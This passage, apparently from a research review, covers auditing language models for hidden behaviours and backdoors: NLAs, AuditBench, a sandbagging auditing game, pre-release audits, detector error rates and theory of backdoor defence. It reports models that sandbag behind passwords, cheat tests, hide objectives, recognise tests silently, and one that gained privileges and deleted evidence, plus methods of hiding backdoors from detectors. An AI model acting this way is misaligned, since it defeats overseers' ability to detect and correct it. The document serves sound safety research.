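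The invented documents probably made the hidden objective easier to find with every method. Marks points out that the model had been trained on many explicit statements of that objective. When the model generated text from an empty prompt, 2.4% of the texts revealed something about the biases. Marks expects this would have been close to 0% if the documents had been mixed into the original pretraining data.

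### Descriptions of activations in plain language

Later versions of the game replaced the human teams with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to test a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the audited model. The verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

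$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)$$

Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote, which helps keep the descriptions readable. In the finished NLAs, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The loss rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true, and the descriptions often contain invented details.

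The agents had to discover that the model's odd habits came from what it had learned about reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the NLA they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA mainly helped the agents connect a habit they had already seen to its cause, and did not help them find many more individual habits.

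An SAE trained on ordinary text did not reliably help. It had features for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. In an earlier rerun of the game, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one not trained on them. The human team's quick success may also have depended on having an SAE trained on those documents.

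The NLA's own training did not include the documents, but it started as a copy of a model that had been trained on them. Its mention of the Oxford study may have come from the verbaliser's parameters as much as from the activation. This makes the result weaker evidence about what the activation contained, though an auditor would still find the description useful. The descriptions also depended on the layer used. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

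### Fifty-six models and a standard auditor

Testing a single model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, which has 14 hidden behaviours, each planted in four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. In every test, a system prompt tells the model that it is a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

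The four versions combine two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of training the model not to reveal it. The "transcript" models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The "document" models learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. When questioned at this stage, transcript models described their behaviour about 9% of the time and document models about 51%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

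To reduce these rates, the researchers collected answers that revealed the behaviour and rewrote them to remove the admission. They trained half the models on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises the original answers. KTO made the models less likely to reveal their behaviour than SFT did.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In all 13 settings it can chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of them it has one additional tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if another model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. Each setting has 16 runs per target model, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

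| Additional tool | What the agent gets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | It writes the start of a reply, has the model write the user's messages, or has it continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Results of 50 conversations by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper model writes up to 100 prompts and reply openings at once | 51.6% |
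| Scaffolded user sampling | The same, for user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The same, for raw text | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | A second reply, with a direction for honesty added to the activations | 22.3% |

An earlier version of the results put chat alone at about 37%. Sheshadri and colleagues then found that training on the KTO data had caused some models to write the user's next message, so they corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. The table gives the later results.

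There were four white-box tools besides honesty steering. One steers the model with a direction derived from prompts that lead it to reveal its behaviour. Another lists SAE features. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer to show which tokens score highest there. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

White-box tools helped with only one of the four kinds of model, document models with SFT. On these, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. Honesty steering scored 11 percentage points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, while SAE features and the logit lens helped little. White-box tools made almost no difference on transcript models with SFT, and they did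 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone on KTO models.

The best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also performed unevenly. It found the behaviour in 87% of runs on document models with SFT and 83% on those with KTO, but its overall average of 58% implies only about 31% on the transcript models. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on transcript models with KTO. Much of the apparent advantage of black-box tools therefore comes from models that were trained on descriptions of their own behaviour and repeat them when continuing a text.

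### Two behaviours that chat usually missed

One AuditBench behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation, which the model expresses only when discussing particular laws. In the document model with SFT, the agent found it in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight with SAE features. The feature list included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, so the agent asked about AI policy until it noticed that the model was critical of AI regulation but not of other regulation.

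In this example, the SAE features helped by giving the agent a topic to ask about, though they did not reveal the behaviour itself. Other tools did better on the same model. The agent found the answer in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 runs each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools, including the filter that selects which SAE features the agent sees.

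The behaviour most like a backdoor is the effusive praise for users from one company, Anthropic. The agent rarely found it by chatting with the model, and no white-box tool helped. In scaffolded user sampling, the target model writes the user's side of a conversation. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this method, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document model with SFT and 14 of 16 on the transcript model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gets triggers out of a model in much the same way.

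The white-box tools may have missed this behaviour because of how they are designed. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools always run on the same 50 general questions, and the agent can't run them on its own prompts. If none of those questions mentions Anthropic, the features involved in the praise may never become active.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and had another model judge whether its output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

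Part of the problem is that the agent used its tools too little or badly. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. With prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions use the same techniques but automatically generate many varied prompts, which accounts for most of the difference between about 35% and more than 50%.

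Tools can also distract the agent. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. With Petri, the agent questioned the model about a third as often and missed behaviours it would normally have found. For example, it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in 37 with Petri.

Even clear evidence does not always suggest the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. Its active SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The relevance is clear to someone who knows the answer, but the agent did not know it and asked general questions about puzzles and code instead. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grows increasingly cheerful during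 a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

The benchmark measures how much each tool helps one particular auditing agent, which may use much less information than the tool provides. A more capable agent might use more of it.

### Newer tools

Activation oracles had done better in their original tests, on models trained to keep a single secret. In Anthropic's example, a model has learned to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle has to name the word from the model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that the oracles beat other interpretability methods on all the secret-keeping tasks, and matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could change an oracle's score by 10% in either direction. Their oracles also confidently made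 up answers, which are hard to spot because the question supplies their topic.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one base model, then trained a single small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor attaches the add-on to a new copy and asks whether it does anything unusual. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The 53% and 44% figures differ from the current AuditBench results, where the best black-box tool reaches 58%, so the add-on's lead may be smaller.

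The add-on requires access to the model's weights but doesn't show how the model works. It also produces many false reports, because it tends to describe the behaviours it was trained to report even when a model doesn't have them. AuditBench barely penalises this, because every model has a planted behaviour and nine of the ten guesses can be wrong. On the Llama version of the model that pleases reward models, the add-on brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them.

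An ordinary introspection tool can also memorise the models it learns from. *WaXup* (2026) found that this happened quickly when the tool was trained on 520 models, and uses averages of models' weights as extra training data. Model-diffing methods have also done well on the document models.

A better steering direction may help the agent find many more hidden behaviours. With the honesty direction from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the agent found 83% to 91% of behaviours in the document models. In the same tests, it found 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% with no steering. The poor result for honesty steering in AuditBench therefore reflects that version of the tool more than steering in general. However, scaffolded text completion already does about as well on the document models, and the new direction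 was not tested on the harder transcript models.

### A game with innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, but an auditing game run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute also included models without one. In that game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they performed worse on tests than they could.

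Two of the five models had been built to hide some of their abilities. One, called Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on most tasks unless a password came before the system prompt. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking exercises that used software tools. Indenting the description of the tools by two spaces instead of four acted as a password and restored its full ability. The other three models had no hidden abilities, but the red team had given two of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The third was a small public model padded with layers that did nothing.

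The blue team worked for 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, and classified only Oak correctly. They relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. They thought each benign model was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was sandbagging, but its mistakes looked like those of a weak model because it had learned to copy one.

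A white-box method had given the blue team reason to suspect Cedar. The team had trained linear probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and the scores were high for Cedar across many tasks. Later checks confirmed that the scores fell when the password was present. But the probes also responded to double negatives, as the red team had expected, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on them. Unlike the AuditBench agent, the blue team had reason to be cautious, because a false alarm would have counted against it.

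In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on one correct answer greatly improved Cedar's performance, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The team also cleared one innocent model but changed their mind about Oak, so they finished with two correct answers out of five. The same training sometimes improved innocent models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

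Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. Some features looked suspicious, but it was unclear whether they would have helped the blue team avoid false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection add-on later described sandbagging in 33% of its answers about the two sandbagging models, compared with 16% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. This is a useful signal, but the add-on did not identify what either model was doing.

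### Audits before release

Anthropic has also used interpretability to examine new models before release, when nobody knows whether there is anything to find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data for a cause and found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language. Because nobody had planted this fault, it is an unusually realistic success for a white-box tool, though the tool helped to find the cause of a symptom that was already obvious in the outputs.

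NLA descriptions also suggested that models sometimes recognise tests without mentioning it. In one test of whether Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions indicated such recognition in 16% of cases, although the model never said so. The rate was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary use. These rates can't be checked directly, but they moved in the expected direction when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or steered the model's representation of being tested. This matters for audits because a model could behave well only when it recognises a test.

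*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two more cases. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained system privileges it should not have had and then deleted the evidence. NLA descriptions presented the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLA descriptions referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

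These reports all come from the company that developed the tool, and they describe cases in which it found something. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence against the common objection that such tools may simply rephrase the nearby text without reading the activation. It applied verbalisers trained only on ordinary models to copies that had learned to play Taboo. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, though hints in the text might have helped.

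Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLA descriptions reveal why a model gave a wrong answer. They marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked whether the model would have answered differently without the mark. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes they made to the method helped. An auditor who suspects a trigger needs to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In a study that Bazzani and Mossing cite, several white-box methods, including NLAs, were no better at this than reading the transcript.

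### Weak tools or easy targets

These results could mean that white-box tools so far add little to an audit. The strongest evidence comes from the AuditBench models trained with KTO. That training penalised what the models said about themselves and did not target any white-box tool, yet those tools became less useful than chat alone. This happened even though Sheshadri and colleagues had put considerable effort into filtering the tools' output to make it usable.

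The other explanation is that the planted behaviours are too easy to bring out by prompting. A flattering model flatters almost everyone, so an auditor can notice this without looking inside it, and a model trained on documents can be prompted to repeat them. If so, white-box tools should help where prompting fails, but in AuditBench they mostly don't. On the models trained on transcripts and with KTO, neither white-box nor black-box tools worked much better than chatting with the model.

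Some of those models may be poor tests of any tool because their planted behaviour may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened 13 of the smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models. Only seven showed their behaviour both on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. The Llama versions all show their behaviour more than the original Llama model does, but to varying degrees.

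White-box tools have been most useful when auditors could already see a symptom and wanted to find its cause, as with the chocolate in the omelette and the replies in Russian. AuditBench scores auditors only on identifying the behaviour, not on explaining its cause. None of its behaviours has a secret trigger. Cedar and Oak did have secret passwords, but these switched the bad behaviour off, so the blue team could observe it without knowing them. With an ordinary backdoor, the team would have needed the trigger to see the behaviour.

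## How much a clean audit result proves

When an audit finds nothing, concluding that the model is clean means assuming that the auditor's tool examines the part of the model where the behaviour would show, that the behaviour leaves a trace there, that the tool works as well on this model as it did on model organisms, and that somebody has measured how often the tool is wrong.

### What a clean result does to the odds

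Finding nothing is evidence of a clean model only if the tool would probably have flagged a tampered one. Write $m$ for the miss rate, the share of tampered models that the tool fails to flag, and $a$ for the false alarm rate, the share of clean models that it flags. By Bayes' rule, a clean result changes the odds of tampering as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m}{1-a}$$

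If the tool passes tampered models as often as clean ones, the fraction is 1 and the result is worthless.

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, showed that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers, all of them at Microsoft, also had AI agents build a detector for such edits. It flagged 91.4% of tampered models and 9.7% of clean ones, without needing an original version for comparison. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 models and someone has tampered with 1% of them:

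| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Clean | 960 | 8,940 | 9,900 |

Only 91 of the 1,051 alarms are correct, or about 9%. Among the 8,949 models that pass, nine have a backdoor, or about 0.1%.

The second figure sounds reassuring largely because a model picked at random from this site had a 99% chance of being clean before anyone tested it. A clean result from the detector divides the odds of tampering by about ten, so a company that initially put the chance of tampering at 50% should still put it at 8.7% afterward.

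An auditor's alarms are much more useful when fewer of them are false. Zeng, Severi and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit models one at a time. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that Astra flagged 73% of 114 tampered models and just one of 103 unedited public models. If 1% of models were tampered with, about 43% of its alarms would be correct. But it gave no verdict on the other 102 public models, so it never called an unedited model clean, and users of such an auditor must decide whether "no verdict" counts as a pass.

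Similar arithmetic applies to monitoring a model in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879, set to catch 80% of attacks, gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. The share of correct alerts depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how rare the attacks were.

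### How well researchers know the error rates

Researchers often estimate error rates from small samples. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false alarm rate is $a$, the chance of this result is $(1-a)^{13}$, which falls to 5% when $a$ is 0.206. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 21%. The researchers would have needed 299 clean models with no false alarms to lower this limit to 1%.

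The miss rate is uncertain too. The scanner missed five of the 41 models with a fixed reply (12%), and the corresponding upper limit is about 24%. Both limits assume the models are independent examples, but most of the backdoored ones came from a few model families and had the same trigger, so the uncertainty about an unrelated model is greater.

Bulut's study has a much better estimate of false alarms. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, more than 1,400 times. In the main backdoor, a secret phrase makes the model write code that sends web requests to a different address. A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and wrote a one-page summary of the tokens that the change affected most. GPT-6 Astra then read the summary along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false alarm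 rate of 2.2% with an upper limit of 4.07%.

That limit applies only to clean models made in the same way as the 320. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) scores every token by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to it, then compares the scores with those of a few clean fine-tuned models. When the training recipes didn't match, it flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, but zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

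### Looking in the wrong place

A tool can have a low average miss rate and still miss every backdoor of a certain kind. Part of Bulut's summary comes from the model's last MLP layer. When he planted the same backdoor by training small add-on matrices for the attention layers only, the last MLP layer did not change, and that part of the summary was empty. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of these 48 backdoored models.

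The backdoor was working in all 48 models, but an auditor with only the first summary would have passed every one. Bulut made a second summary by running the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listing the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but with this summary GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored models. It also flagged one of 48 clean models.

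The table applies the odds formula to Bulut's results for the weight summary. It uses the 2.2% false alarm rate except in the last row, where there were no false alarms on clean models.

| Hidden change | Models flagged | Clean result divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Requests go to the domain used to design the summary | 40 of 47 | 6.6 |
| Requests go to a new domain | 14 of 16 | 7.8 |
| Requests go to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 | 3.1 |
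| The code sends an extra request | 6 of 15 | 1.6 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another AI model | 2 of 16 | 1.1 |
| One character of the address changes | 0 of 12 | 1.0 |
| First backdoor, planted with add-on matrices | 0 of 48 | 1.0 |

The groups are small, so the factors are rough. Still, the same clean result can be fairly good evidence against one backdoor and no evidence against another, and an auditor who doesn't know what might be hidden can't tell which row applies.

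A tool can also miss a backdoor's trace even when it is applied in the right place. When some sparse autoencoders trained without the Gaperon triggers reconstruct the model's activations, the triggers work poorly or not at all, so an auditor using those autoencoders would have little left to find. In Bulut's main experiment, six of the seven missed summaries contained the word that pointed to the backdoor, but it usually appeared in only one or two of 80 rows, and GPT-6 Astra did not act on it.

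A backdoor can also leave a trace that isn't part of its mechanism. Khilar's method ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 cases it was tested on, which were ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The backdoor could work without the trace, so an audit that finds no trace can't rule out a backdoor.

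### From model organisms to a real model

The error rates in this field come almost entirely from models that researchers tampered with themselves. The 91.4% figure, for instance, covers edits made with one technique, so it doesn't measure how often the same detector would detect a backdoor that came from poisoned training data.

Detectors can become much less accurate when less of the training data is poisoned. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) retested detectors for image classifiers. One had a published accuracy of 95% when 5% of the training data was poisoned, and another had 100%. With 0.1% poisoned, their accuracies were 54% and 72%. Bulut's detection rate fell less, over a narrower range, from 15 of 16 backdoored models at a poisoning rate of 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%. He did not test lower rates, but Souly and colleagues were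 able to plant backdoors with 250 documents, which made up a far smaller share of the training data.

Narrow fine-tuning also leaves unusually strong traces, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found, so detection probably looks easier than it is. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* concludes that methods based on weights work best on small models and get much worse on large, complex ones, where the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Bulut's method did find all nine backdoors in one model, but that model was small, with 1 billion parameters.

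These results suggest that the miss rate on a real model is more likely to be above the published figure than below it, but an auditor can't use them to calculate a correction.

### Attackers who prepare for the audit

The attackers discussed so far did nothing to avoid detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some models a backdoor that no efficient test of the model can detect. Khilar found that an attacker who knows how a detector works can train a model to hide the signal the detector relies on.

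These results leave open another kind of defence. An audit asks whether a model has a backdoor anywhere, which means considering every possible input. A monitor only has to decide whether the input in front of it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this easier task is possible. They do so with a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

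1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

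The defender has a full description of the function and can run it on more inputs from $\mathcal{D}$. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

The trigger has to be random. If attackers could choose it, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and call either one the original. The defender would have no basis for choosing between them.

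### When defence is possible

The first theorem puts no limit on the defender's computing time. The defender's best chance of winning is then

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, so it measures how flexible the class is. The defender can win reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

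A rarer backdoor is easier to defend against. The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on a limited number of random inputs and uses them to predict the output on the input in question. If the backdoor is rare, the sample will probably miss it, and the prediction will match the original function's output. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger.

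With the constants in the proof, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most about $15\,d\,\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this is 1.5%. But *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center, which also produced the theorems, puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the bound is better than guessing only if the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 240 billion. Learning often works better in practice than such bounds suggest, but the defender would still have to train new models repeatedly, and the exact strategy in the proof takes exponential time.

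The other theorems limit the defender to polynomial time, which rules out that strategy. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defence exists too. Christiano and colleagues show that the reverse is false by constructing a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, in an idealised model of computation. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Such circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient method is guaranteed to work on every network. A method might still work on the networks that ordinary training produces.

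Another result is closer to interpretability. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. For small trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender can count the bits the tree checked and raise an alarm if there were too many. A tree with 1,000 leaves checks 30 or more bits on fewer than one random input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path to single them out, in either the original tree or the backdoored one. Because the trigger is random, it is unlikely to follow a long path in the original, so the long path is probably in the backdoored tree.

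This check takes no longer than running the tree once and uses no other examples. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it is based on how the function reached its answer. They hope to find similar defences for other kinds of function, but a counterexample by Thomas Read shows that looking for unusual activity isn't always enough. His example is a logical formula whose output differs from that of a simpler formula on only one input. When the input is random, every gate in the formula still receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so no gate has a rare state that would reveal the backdoor.

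### When nobody designed the behaviour to stay hidden

One reply to these results is that ordinary poisoning involves no cryptography. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes this precise for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples produces a working backdoor, the model has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for such a defender to learn.

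Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on the number at a single position. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models applied it correctly to 86–94% of new lists, and the defenders' models to 85–93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. On that rule, both the attackers' and the defenders' models stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

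This result removes a theoretical obstacle to working out a trigger rule, but an auditor who has found nothing has no labelled triggers to learn from. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem. The result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

Accidental biases involve even less concealment, since nobody trained the hiring models to evade a test. An auditor can check for a suspected bias by swapping the names on a CV, and a clean result is good evidence against that bias in that setting. But the TrojAI report warns that accidental faults can also be security risks. A classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass has a "natural trojan", which an attacker may be able to exploit much like a planted trigger.

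The theory also fits deceptive alignment badly, though this accidental behaviour was ARC's motive for studying backdoors. A deceptively aligned model would learn to behave well in training and badly when it sees signs that training is over. This trigger isn't chosen at random, and a defence that trains new models might reproduce the problem. However, the developer can observe the whole training process, which the defender in the game can't. ARC suggests that this information might make detection feasible even in a model that is hard to interpret.

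Another reply is that auditors can use several tools. If two checks each miss 10% of tampered models and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. In Bulut's results for the 47 models with the main backdoor, the weight summary flagged 40 and the summary from running the models flagged 46. Together they caught all 47. For the 48 models with add-on matrices, the weight summary added nothing to the 41 flagged using the other summary.

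A combination of a weight comparison, a trigger search and a run-time monitor is harder for an attacker to defeat than a single known detector. But adding checks also adds false alarms, and two tools that rely on the same trace may fail together. Zeng, Severi and colleagues recommend combining audits with measures that don't depend on detection, such as using models from traceable sources and keeping passwords and production systems out of an AI agent's reach. Restricting access this way reduces the damage a backdoor can do even if every audit misses it.
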